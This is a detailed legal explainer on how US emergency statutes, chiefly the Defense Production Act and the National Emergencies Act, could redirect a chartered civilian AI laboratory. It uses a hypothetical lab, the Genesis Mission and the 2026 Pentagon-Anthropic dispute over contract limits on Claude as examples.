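# Emergency legal powers that could override a civilian AI program's charter in the United States

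## What a civilian charter is and how emergency law reaches it

Emergency powers in the United States come mostly from statutes. Over the past century, Congress has passed laws that let the president put military orders ahead of civilian ones, freeze dealings with foreigners, keep inventions secret or take over property. Some of these laws apply only after a president declares an emergency, while others are used every day. A state-backed AI program for medicine or climate science would be subject to all of them from the start, whatever its founders intended.

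A civilian charter is a program's founding law, which limits it to non-military purposes. A familiar American model is the 1958 act that created NASA, in which Congress gave civilian space work to a new agency and left weapons and military operations to the Defense Department. A charter's statutory firewall is the set of provisions that forbid or restrict military control, use or funding. A charter can have a civilian purpose and hardly any firewall. For example, if it only dedicates the program to "the benefit of all humanity," an official may well be able to justify lending the program's computers to the Air Force, because no provision forbids the loan.

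### Where a charter ranks

The Constitution ranks above every other source of law, even in a crisis. The Congressional Research Service (2019), the research arm of Congress, points out that the only constitutional provision that can be suspended in an emergency is the one on habeas corpus (the right to challenge a detention in court). Courts can review how the executive uses emergency powers. Statutes rank second, followed by executive orders, which are the president's written directions to the executive branch. An executive order needs a basis in the Constitution or a statute, and the next president can revoke it with a signature. Contracts rank lowest. They bind the parties, but a government that breaks one usually owes money and does not have to perform.

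A charter is a statute, so no president can repeal it by executive order and no agency can waive it by contract. But the main emergency powers are also statutes, so they have the same legal rank as the charter. Most of the legal difficulty comes from having to resolve conflicts between them on other grounds.

### The example laboratory

An invented example helps distinguish the powers. A federal civilian department owns a laboratory, including its buildings, computers and the AI models it trains. A contractor hires the staff and runs the laboratory, as contractors do at nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories. The laboratory buys chips and cloud computing from private companies, and a statute limits it to civilian work.

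The federal owner is exposed because the department's head answers to the president, who can usually dismiss a cabinet secretary at will. The White House can use the department to shape the laboratory's budget request, its priorities and the secrecy of its results. The contractor is a private organization, so laws that let the government give orders to companies can apply to it directly, and its contract is open to renegotiation. The suppliers are the easiest to overlook because a charter would normally regulate the laboratory and not the firms that sell to it. Yet a government order that sends the next year's chips to the military could stop the laboratory's work.

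### The Genesis Mission, a program without a firewall

The Genesis Mission, the nearest real program, has no such limits. President Trump launched this effort, led by the Energy Department to apply AI to science, by an executive order of November 24, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). He likened it to the Manhattan Project and listed stronger national security among its aims, along with faster discovery and energy dominance. The order tells the energy secretary to build a shared computing system, the American Science and Security Platform, and to secure it in line with its "national security and competitiveness mission". No clause confines the platform to civilian use. The closing provisions preserve every power that other laws give to federal agencies and create no right enforceable against the government in court, so a scientist who objected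 to a weapons project could not sue under the order.

The Genesis Mission included military work from the outset. At the launch, the Energy Department named national security as one of three areas of focus, according to the American Institute of Physics. By July 2026 more than 15 agencies had joined, including the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) includes a project that uses AI to speed up the design, testing and certification of conventional and nuclear weapon components. The full list of challenges in the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* includes nuclear deterrence and "American space superiority" alongside childhood cancer and water forecasting.

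The military may become one of Genesis's largest funders without needing any emergency power. The Department of War said it was on track to commit over $200 million to Genesis challenges in fiscal 2026 and over $1.3 billion in fiscal 2027, as Skinner reported for SSTI, a nonprofit that follows research policy. Senate appropriators proposed a ceiling of about $467.8 million for Genesis work in three Energy Department offices for fiscal 2027, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. These figures do not measure quite the same thing, and Congress had not passed the 2027 budget by late November.

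The program's director, Darío Gil, told Wilkinson that it could not reach its full scale "without Congress making it their own". The *GENESIS Act* (2025), which Representative Kennedy of Utah introduced in the U.S. Congress in December 2025, would do that with a single sentence giving the executive order the force of law "notwithstanding any other provision of law or Executive order". If it passed, a later president could no longer cancel the program alone. It would add no firewall, because the order has none. The "notwithstanding" clause would also sit oddly with the order's text, because it would place the order above all other law even though the order repeatedly directs agencies to act consistently with applicable law.

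### How a president declares an emergency, and who can end it

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976, after a Senate committee set out to study an emergency that President Truman had declared in 1950 and found four declarations still in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025). The Act regulates how a president activates powers that Congress has granted in other statutes. It grants no new powers itself.

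Powers that a statute reserves for a national emergency take effect only after the president specifically declares one, according to the text of the National Emergencies Act reproduced by Legislationline. The Act does not define "national emergency." The president must also name the provisions of law to be used, either in the declaration or in executive orders published in the Federal Register and sent to Congress. Under the U.S. Code, the emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the 90 days before, the president publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress. Presidents routinely renew emergencies. More than 40 are in effect, the oldest from 1979, according to *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the government watchdog group POGO.

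Ending an emergency against the president's wishes is much harder because of *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a deportation case. The Act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which both houses pass without sending it to the president. In *Chadha*, the immigration service had let Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, remain in the country, and the House of Representatives voted on its own to reverse that decision, as a statute allowed. The Supreme Court held that the vote was legislation because it altered Chadha's legal rights, and that legislation must pass both houses and then go to the president for signature or veto. Two weeks later, the Court let stand a ruling against a legislative veto exercised by both houses together, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026).

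So Congress amended the Act in 1985. An emergency now ends when the president proclaims its end or when a joint resolution becomes law. Because the president can veto a joint resolution, Congress in practice needs two-thirds of each house to end an emergency the president wants to continue. The Act gives a committee 15 days to report a resolution and allows three more for a floor vote, but the president can still veto the result. The Congressional Research Service found that members had submitted 16 such resolutions by February 2025 and that one had become law, the 2023 resolution that ended the COVID-19 emergency, which President Biden signed. In 2026 the House passed another, on an emergency declared in February 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Finance Committee the next day, according to the legislative tracker Congress Docket's page *Relating to a national emergency by the President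 on February 1, 2025* (2025).

*Chadha* also matters for anyone writing a charter. Suppose Congress let the president lend the example laboratory to the military in a crisis unless either house objected. A court would strike out the veto but probably keep the lending power, because courts have generally cut unconstitutional vetoes out of statutes and kept the rest, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The president could then lend the laboratory without the check that the drafters intended. If the charter instead required Congress's prior approval, the president would not have the power unless Congress acted. The *Article One Act* (2026), a draft bill put before the U.S. Congress in June 2026, would apply that principle to emergencies themselves.

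### Most of the powers need no declaration

This procedure covers only some of the powers that could apply to the example laboratory. The table sorts those powers by whether they depend on a declared emergency.

| Power | Declaration needed? | What opens it |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (DPA), the 1950 law that lets the president put defense orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities | No | A judgment that the order will promote the national defense |
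| Seizure of facilities | Varies | Some statutes require war or the threat of war, others a supplier's refusal of a military order |
| Government use of a patented invention without consent | No | Government need; the owner can sue for payment |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law on transactions with a foreign interest | Yes | A declared emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad |
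| Export controls | No | Commerce Department rules |
| Secrecy order, which withholds a patent and forbids disclosure of the invention | No | An agency's view that disclosure would harm national security; a declared emergency can prolong the order |
| Restricted Data, nuclear information that the law treats as secret from its creation | No | The content of the information |
| Ordinary classification | No | A decision by an authorized official |
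| Conversion clause, a provision in a civilian body's own law that opens it to military service | Varies | Whatever trigger Congress wrote into the clause |
| Public Law 85-804, a 1958 law on changing defense-related contracts outside the usual rules | Yes | A declared emergency, but Congress exempted this law from the procedures of the National Emergencies Act |

A president could therefore do much to redirect the laboratory without declaring an emergency. IEEPA is the major power that does require a declaration, but with 40-odd emergencies already in effect, a new one would attract little attention.

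### When the charter and an emergency statute collide

Courts usually begin with Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in the 1952 Supreme Court case that ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Jackson sorted presidential acts by their relation to the will of Congress. When Congress has authorized an act, expressly or by implication, presidential power is at its greatest, because it combines the president's own authority with everything Congress can delegate. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome tends to depend on circumstances. When the act goes against the will of Congress, presidential power is at its "lowest ebb", because the president can rely only on the office's constitutional powers, minus whatever powers Congress has over the matter.

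The executive branch accepts that court doctrine of this kind binds it. The Office of Legal Counsel told the government's lawyers so in *The Constitutional Separation of Powers Between the President and Congress* (1996), though it also claimed that the executive has an independent duty to interpret the Constitution. The office later warned that parts of the memorandum may be out of date.

Jackson's scheme does not by itself settle the example laboratory's case. A charter that bans military use appears to put presidential power at its lowest ebb. The president's lawyers would reply that the DPA is also the will of Congress and puts that power at its height. A court has to decide which statute governs before it can apply the scheme, and it does so using the ordinary rules for statutes in conflict.

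When two statutes conflict, one rule is that courts apply the specific statute over the general one. Another is that they apply the later statute over the earlier, but courts are reluctant to find that Congress repealed a law without mentioning it, and they give effect to both laws if they can. In *Morton v. Mancari* (1974), the Supreme Court held that a 1972 ban on discrimination in federal jobs did not repeal a narrower 1934 law that gave Native Americans a hiring preference in the Bureau of Indian Affairs.

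Congress can also state in the text which provision prevails. The phrase "notwithstanding any other provision of law" does this, and the Supreme Court read it as a clear signal of that intention in *Cisneros v. Alpine Ridge Group* (1993). But the phrase has an effect only where two provisions conflict, and both may contain it. It can also be too vague. Under the National Emergencies Act, a later law displaces the Act's rules on declaring and ending emergencies only if it refers to them and declares in specific terms that it supersedes them. This requirement would arguably not apply to a charter that merely exempted the laboratory from the DPA, but it would apply to one that tried to change how emergencies begin or end, and "any other law" would not satisfy it.

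A hypothetical 2027 charter says, "Notwithstanding any other law, no federal officer may use the Laboratory for a military purpose." Two years later, the president invokes the Defense Production Act and orders the Laboratory's contractor to put a Pentagon project first.

The laboratory's lawyers seem to have every rule on their side. The charter concerns a single laboratory, while the DPA covers the whole economy. The charter is also 77 years newer and contains the "notwithstanding" clause.

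The government can answer each point. For defense orders, the DPA is the more specific statute, and the charter is a general rule about all uses at all times. The DPA's main powers expire unless Congress renews them, so if Congress renewed them in 2028, the DPA would arguably be the later law, although a court might give little weight to a bare extension of a deadline. Finally, the government can argue that there is no conflict for the clause to resolve, because a federal officer who places an order with a private company is not using the laboratory.

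The laboratory has the better case against the order to the contractor, because the Pentagon's project would run on the laboratory's own machines and denying a conflict seems like a play on words. The result changes if the president sends the order to the chip supplier. The sample sentence would not apply because the order would not involve using the laboratory, and the laboratory would have to wait for its chips.

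The laboratory's lawyers could also invoke the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress before the executive uses a power of vast significance. The Supreme Court adopted the name in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), a case about power plant emissions. Using general words about "services" and "facilities" to turn a national civilian AI program over to the military might well be that significant, but moving one shipment of chips up a delivery list almost certainly would not be.

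## How the Defense Production Act puts defense work first

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, in the first months of the Korean War. Three of its seven original titles remain. Title I covers priorities and allocations, Title III lets the government pay companies to expand production, and Title VII contains definitions, reporting powers and legal protections. Congress repealed the other four in 2009, including a long-lapsed title on requisitioning property, according to the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2023).

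Title I is the part of the act that could redirect the example laboratory, mainly through section 101(a), which appears in the U.S. Code as *Priority in contracts and orders*. The president may require companies to perform contracts that the president considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" before any others, and may require any person capable of performing such contracts to accept them to secure that priority. The president may also allocate materials, services and facilities to promote the national defense, on whatever conditions the president considers necessary or appropriate.

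These are three separate powers. Priority changes the order of work a company has already agreed to do. If the laboratory's cloud company also has a Pentagon contract, the Pentagon's jobs would run first. Compelled acceptance requires a company to take an order it would otherwise refuse, so the laboratory's contractor could have to take on a Pentagon project it never bid for. Allocation lets the government tell the cloud company how much of its capacity may go to each use, even before the Pentagon has ordered anything.

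The power in Section 101 to make companies accept contracts and put them first does not cover employment contracts. A president could therefore order the contractor to take on a weapons project but could not order its scientists to stay and work on it.

The Act's definition of "national defense", as reproduced by FindLaw, extends beyond the armed forces to energy production, homeland security, space, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. President Trump invoked Title I in 2020 for ventilators and protective equipment, and President Biden later did so for the ingredients of infant formula. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into a general-purpose tool of economic intervention. Because the definition is so broad, a charter that bans only "military"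 use leaves a gap. If the Department of Homeland Security wanted to use the laboratory's models to find weaknesses in the power grid, that work would be national defense under the Act but might well not be military.

### How an order gets its rating

President Obama delegated the power to issue these orders to cabinet secretaries in Executive Order 13603 of 2012, which appears as a note to the *Civilian personnel* section of the U.S. Code. The energy secretary handles energy, the health secretary health resources, and a few other departments their own fields. The commerce secretary handles everything else, including chips and computing. A cabinet secretary must also have determined in writing that the program behind the order is necessary or appropriate for national defense. The defense secretary makes that determination for military programs, so the Pentagon in effect certifies its own needs.

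The Commerce Department then authorizes other agencies to put priority ratings on their purchases, under rules in the *Commerce and Foreign Trade* title of the Code of Federal Regulations. A supplier must accept a rated order and fill it before unrated work, subject to listed exceptions. The order must include a rating, a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count), an authorized signature and a statement that it is certified for national defense use.

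The rating combines a priority level with a code for the program. DO-A7, for example, marks a DO order for defense electronics and communications equipment. DO orders go ahead of unrated ones, and DX orders go ahead of both. A directive from Commerce can outrank a DX order. A supplier that can meet all its delivery dates does not have to reorder its work.

Ratings also travel down the supply chain. A company that receives a rated order must generally use the same rating when it buys what it needs to fill the order. In the regulation's example, the maker of a navigation system passes its rating on to its semiconductor supplier. A rated order placed with a company that the laboratory has never dealt with could therefore delay the laboratory's chips. An agency can also add a rating to an unrated contract, and the preference starts on the day the supplier receives the change.

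The laboratory's contractor might have used priority ratings in its other work. One purpose of the U.S. Department of Energy's *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026), an internal order approved in August, is to inform the contractors that run the department's sites of their authority to use these ratings. A laboratory with no approved defense program would have no ratings to use, so in a shortage suppliers would fill its neighbors' rated orders first.

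### When a company can refuse

A company may not charge more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one, or set different terms. It has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order. An agency responding to a disaster that has already happened can demand an answer in as little as six hours.

The rules require a supplier to refuse a delivery date that it cannot meet, or that would interfere with rated orders of equal or higher priority it has already accepted. It must then offer the earliest date it can meet. It cannot refuse a date because its schedule is full of civilian work.

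A supplier may also choose to refuse an order on five other grounds, unless Commerce directs otherwise. It may refuse if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale, if it does not supply the item or perform the service ordered, or if it makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years. It may also refuse a private buyer who makes the item, or an order that would violate another Commerce rule or order under the Act or related laws, but these last two grounds would rarely help the laboratory.

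A laboratory that only models the climate could probably refuse to write targeting software, since it performs no such service. Raw computing time is harder to withhold. If the laboratory has never sold any, it can rely on the own-use exception. But if it sold a tenth of its computing time to universities last year, it would probably have to accept rated orders for at least that much. It is also unclear whether a ban on military use counts as a term of sale under the terms-of-sale exception. This question gained practical importance when the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in 2026.

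None of the listed grounds covers an order that would violate another act of Congress. The charter still outranks a Commerce regulation, but the contractor would have to base its defense on law outside that regulation and would probably end up in court.

A person who willfully disobeys an order under Title I faces up to $10,000 in fines, a year in prison, or both. The penalty section comes right after *Hoarding of designated scarce materials* in the U.S. Code. The fine is trivial for a cloud company, but its executives would take the risk of prison seriously. The government can also ask a court for an injunction. In criminal statutes, "willfully" usually means that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, so a contractor that openly relied on the charter and asked a court to rule would have a decent defense.

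Congress has limited the president's power in a few areas. An order can force a private person to help with chemical or biological warfare capabilities only if the president, or a designee of cabinet rank, authorizes it. Under the Act, the president also needs Congress's approval to ration gasoline among classes of consumers. Title I has no comparable exception for AI or civilian research.

### What the scarcity finding limits

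Under Section 101(b), the president can use these powers to control the general distribution of a material in the marketplace only after making two findings. The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense. The second is that defense needs cannot otherwise be met without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

Summaries differ on when the president must make these findings. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) treats them as a condition for any use of Title I. If that were right, the Pentagon could not place any rated orders for AI chips until the president had found chips to be scarce.

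The Defense Production Act requires scarcity findings only when the government uses Title I "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market", so an ordinary rated order doesn't need them. The provision's history supports this reading. Congress amended it in 1953 to keep the powers for defense production while generally ending them for the civilian market. Executive Order 13603 and the Commerce regulations make the same distinction.

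On July 30, President Trump made both findings for minerals that recyclers can recover from waste, in the White House's *Presidential Determination* (2026). Commerce then issued an allocation order on shredded battery material and tungsten scrap. From August 27, American sellers had to allocate all their monthly sales of these materials to U.S. persons unless Commerce granted an exception, according to *BIS Imposes Critical Minerals Export Restrictions on Black Mass and Tungsten Waste* by Rosenbaum, Tabor and colleagues (2026). The order restricts who may buy in an entire market, whether or not the military is the customer. A similar order could limit sales of AI chips to approved users, which might not include the laboratory.

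The word "material" may not cover cloud computing, because chips are plainly material but renting time on them is a service. Executive Order 13603 extends the procedure to "applicable services", so a president who followed it would probably make the findings for data-center time too, though another president could amend the order.

### Whom an order can reach

The Act defines a "person" to include individuals, companies, associations and state and local governments, but does not mention federal agencies. The word "includes" leaves some room to argue that they are covered, but the Supreme Court presumes that "person" in a statute does not cover the federal government. It applied that presumption in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), a patent case. The Commerce regulations do count the federal government as a person for purposes of administering the system, but this seems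 aimed at agencies that place orders rather than agencies that might receive them.

A rated order therefore probably can't reach the civilian department that owns the laboratory. The government could try allocation instead, since the allocation clause covers "facilities" without saying who must own them. But Commerce's rules impose the duty to obey allocation orders on persons, and the criminal penalty also applies to persons. In practice, a president would instruct the department's secretary directly, and the charter would limit what the secretary could lawfully do.

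The contractor counts as a person under the act, whether it is a company or a university, even a state university. Its best argument against an order is that section 101(a) allows the president to compel only those "capable" of performing the contract. The computers belong to the department, and the charter forbids their military use, so the contractor arguably has no lawful capacity to perform the order on them. That argument protects the laboratory's machines and models but not any computers the contractor owns elsewhere, and the contractor might have to move staff to a Pentagon project there.

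The chip and cloud companies have no such argument, because they own what they sell and the charter does not cover them.

### How allocation could halve the laboratory's computing power

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation Actions*, Commerce may use allocation only when rated orders cannot meet defense needs or would severely disrupt the ordinary economy for a prolonged period. Commerce must first write a plan describing the shortage and estimating the effect on the civilian market. It can then make a company reserve capacity for future rated orders (a set-aside), tell it to do or stop doing something (a directive), or cap the amount that may go to a specific use (an allotment).

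Suppose the laboratory owns 4,000 AI chips and rents another 12,000 from a cloud company. It plans a 90-day training run on all 16,000. The Pentagon then runs short of computing power, and Commerce orders every large cloud company to set aside 40 percent of its AI chips for rated orders.

The laboratory's supplier has 100,000 chips, all of them rented out. It reserves 40,000 and has 60,000 left for everyone else. If it cut every customer's allotment by 40 percent, the laboratory would keep 7,200 rented chips. But the supplier wants to keep its biggest commercial customers, so it cuts the laboratory to 4,000. Counting its own machines, the laboratory now has 8,000 chips, half of what it had before, so its 90-day training run will take at least 180 days.

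| | Own chips | Rented chips | Total | Length of training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 4,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 | 90 days |
| If the supplier cut all customers equally | 4,000 | 7,200 | 11,200 | About 129 days |
| After the supplier's actual cut | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 180 days |

The charter is intact because no soldier has entered the laboratory and no federal officer has used it for a military purpose. The regulation requires Commerce to distribute allocation orders equitably among suppliers, but it gives the suppliers' customers no right to an equal share.

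The government would also have a good argument that it needed no scarcity finding, because it reserved a share of the chips for defense and let the market distribute the rest. That argument would be much weaker if Commerce had decided which civilian customers got the remaining 60,000.

### Section 707 and the contractor that breaks the charter

If the laboratory sued the cloud company for breach of contract, Section 707 of the Act would probably block the claim. Under that section, nobody is liable for damages or penalties for an act or failure to act that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

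McDonnell Douglas used this defense after it delivered dozens of jets late to Eastern Air Lines during the Vietnam War, blaming military priorities. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court threw out a verdict of more than $24 million for the airline and ordered a new trial. It held that the protection could cover delays caused by informal government pressure as well as by formal ratings. The laboratory could still argue that the set-aside explains only part of its loss, because the supplier chose to cut the laboratory's supply by more than 40 percent, but the word "indirectly" in the statute makes that argument difficult.

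The contractor's position is less clear. Suppose it obeys a rated order to run a Pentagon project on the laboratory's computers, and a judge later rules that the charter forbade the work. Section 707 would probably protect the contractor from damages or a fine, since Congress wrote the section for orders that turn out to be invalid. If the charter set its own penalties for contractors that allow military use, a court would have to decide which statute prevailed.

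The protection covers only compliance with an order, so a contractor that volunteered for the project, or did more than the order required, could not rely on it. It also does not make the order lawful, so a judge could still stop the project. The department could probably still replace the contractor, because losing a contract is not obviously a "penalty". The section also does not make the government pay a company's losses. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), manufacturers of the herbicide Agent Orange had settled claims by Vietnam veterans and wanted the government to reimburse them. The Supreme Court held that section 707 gave them a defense against liability but no right to repayment.

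A cautious contractor would obey a doubtful order first and leave any defense of the charter to others, because it would be immune from damages for complying and could be prosecuted for refusing.

### The 2023 reporting rule for AI developers

Section 705, in Title VII, gives the president the less drastic power to require reports, inspect records and issue subpoenas to carry out the Act. President Biden relied on the Act in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which required companies developing the most powerful AI models to report to the Commerce Department.

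The order set an interim threshold of 10^26 computing operations for training a model, or 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies training models above that threshold had to report their training plans, how they would protect the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) from theft, and the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. Critics objected that Congress had intended section 705 for surveying industry, not for supervising a new technology. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce finished a permanent rule.

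The revocation removed the reporting requirement but left section 705 in place, so another president could try to impose a similar one. The government would learn which models the contractor had trained and what they could do, which would help an official draft a rated order. The reporting itself would not turn the laboratory to military work, so a firewall that bans military use but does not restrict information sharing would not prevent it.

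### Expiry, renewal and the 2026 bill

Congress has recently renewed the Act's temporary powers late and for short periods. The main powers lapsed in October 2025, and Congress revived them in November until September 30, 2026. It then extended them to December 11, when they will lapse unless Congress acts again. The administration was still using the Act that autumn. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported in October on a plan to spend the Act's funds on raising fuel production.

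A lapse would only partly help the laboratory. Commerce's rated-order system also draws authority from the Selective Service Act, so the military could keep using priority ratings. The president's separate Title I power over domestic energy supplies and section 707 would also remain in force. The general allocation power would end, which would rule out a new set-aside like the one that halved the laboratory's computing power.

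The *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (H.R. 7688), a House bill, would extend the Defense Production Act to September 30, 2031, and change Title I. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April. By mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The bill would require a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency for some uses of Title I. It inserts this condition into section 101(b), next to the scarcity findings, so by its text the condition would apply only to control of the civilian market. The Pentagon could go on placing rated orders without any emergency. The Congressional Research Service, however, describes the condition as applying to Title I as a whole. Where the condition did apply, one of the 40-odd emergencies already in effect might satisfy it, but only if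 the government were using its powers to address that emergency.

Other changes could matter more. The bill would limit control of the civilian market to one year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days. It would also delete "or appropriate" from section 101(a), so that any rated order would have to be necessary in the president's judgment. It would raise the maximum fine to $100,000.

The bill would also let agencies waive their own regulations to speed up the purchase of "critical technologies". If AI counted as a critical technology, Commerce could waive the rules that let a supplier refuse an order, including the exceptions for services it does not perform and for things it makes only for itself. The contractor would then have little basis for refusing an order except the charter.

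## Whether production orders can change what an AI model will do

Rated orders and allocations under the Defense Production Act determine who gets a company's product and when. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to change what the military could do with a company's AI model, and possibly how the model behaved. It never issued the order, so no court has decided whether the Act allows this. The dispute led to two major rulings on other powers, and lawyers have argued in some detail about what an order could have required.

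### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These bans were only contractual promises, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them or see how the military used the model.

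That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with data on Americans. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days.

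Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might invoke the DPA to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, though he expected Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The DPA threat had disappeared. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* that the government had treated Claude as both indispensable and dangerous within the same week.

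### Two designations and two courts

A supply-chain risk designation lets the government exclude a vendor from sensitive contracts because of the risk of sabotage or subversion. Congress wrote these powers with foreign suppliers such as Huawei and Kaspersky in mind. According to Endrias and Rozenshtein, the only publicly reported use before 2026 was against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties.

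The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. One is section 3252 of Title 10, a Pentagon procurement law. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends a company's challenge straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two places, and it got opposite results.

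On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the district court in California ruled against the section 3252 designation and the two announcements of February 27. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing them in public, and had given it no notice or chance to respond. She also held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage and does not cover a vendor that openly insists on contract terms. The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic.

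Lin used the DPA threat as evidence against the government, because the Pentagon could hardly consider a company essential enough to compel and also suspect it of sabotage. A Pentagon official had also emailed Amodei on March 4, the day after the formal designation, that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. But Lin did not rule on whether a DPA order would have been lawful, and she accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

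The pro-Trump America First Policy Institute sided with the government. In its statement, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses" of technology the military depends on.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit voted two to one on September 25 to uphold the designation under the 2018 act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the act or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The headline of a report on Reason's legal blog, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), attributed the designation to the company's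 refusal of contract terms rather than its speech, which is nearly the opposite of what Lin found.

The judges had raised similar concerns in their questions in May. Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This reasoning is too broad because it applies to every large AI model, including those of the companies that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

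On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticized the panel for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words described different threats. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

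For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, while Lin's ruling protects much of Anthropic's other business. Preliminary orders had a similar effect in April, when defense contractors could use Claude outside their Pentagon work, according to MeriTalk.

### The same model without the contract limits

The answer under the Defense Production Act (DPA) depends on what the government demands. The smaller demand would remove the two bans from the contract but leave Claude unchanged.

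The government would argue that it is ordering an existing product, because the model's weights and capabilities would stay the same and only the legal terms would change. Lin's finding that the bans were purely contractual supports this argument, because Anthropic would not have to alter any software. The government could also rely on the allocation power, which the president may use "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. On this reading, use for any lawful purpose is one of the conditions.

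Anthropic would reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it does not sell unrestricted Claude to anyone. It could therefore invoke the exceptions for items a supplier does not sell and for buyers who reject its regular terms. Anthropic had already relaxed its ordinary policy for the Pentagon, which supports the government's side because it shows that the terms varied by customer. But the two bans had been in the Pentagon's version from the start, which supports Anthropic's.

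The Commerce Department can override both exceptions, so an administration determined to get the model could prevent the company from using them to refuse. The company would then have to argue that the statute itself does not authorize such an order.

One can reasonably argue that the allocation clause does not let the government rewrite a seller's license for its own benefit. The clause covers the distribution of materials, services and facilities, and its conditions most naturally govern that distribution, as when Commerce told sellers of battery scrap to reserve it for American buyers. Commerce must also describe a certain kind of shortage before it allocates anything, and the Pentagon did not face one, since its complaint was not about the supply of Claude. The government could answer that rated orders fail to meet a defense need whenever the supplier rejects the terms, or it could change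 the rules.

There is little precedent on this question. According to Rozenshtein, James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, has found that presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, said in the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026) that no administration had used the Act to dictate a company's terms of service. He expected the government to lose in court.

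Anthropic could also invoke the major questions doctrine. The government's theory would let a president rewrite any supplier's terms in the name of defense, though two clauses in one contract may seem too small for the doctrine. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that a different emergency statute did not authorize tariffs, and Chief Justice Roberts, writing for three justices, saw no exception to the doctrine for emergency or national security laws. The argument is weaker because that view lacked a majority and because Congress plainly wrote the DPA to direct private industry.

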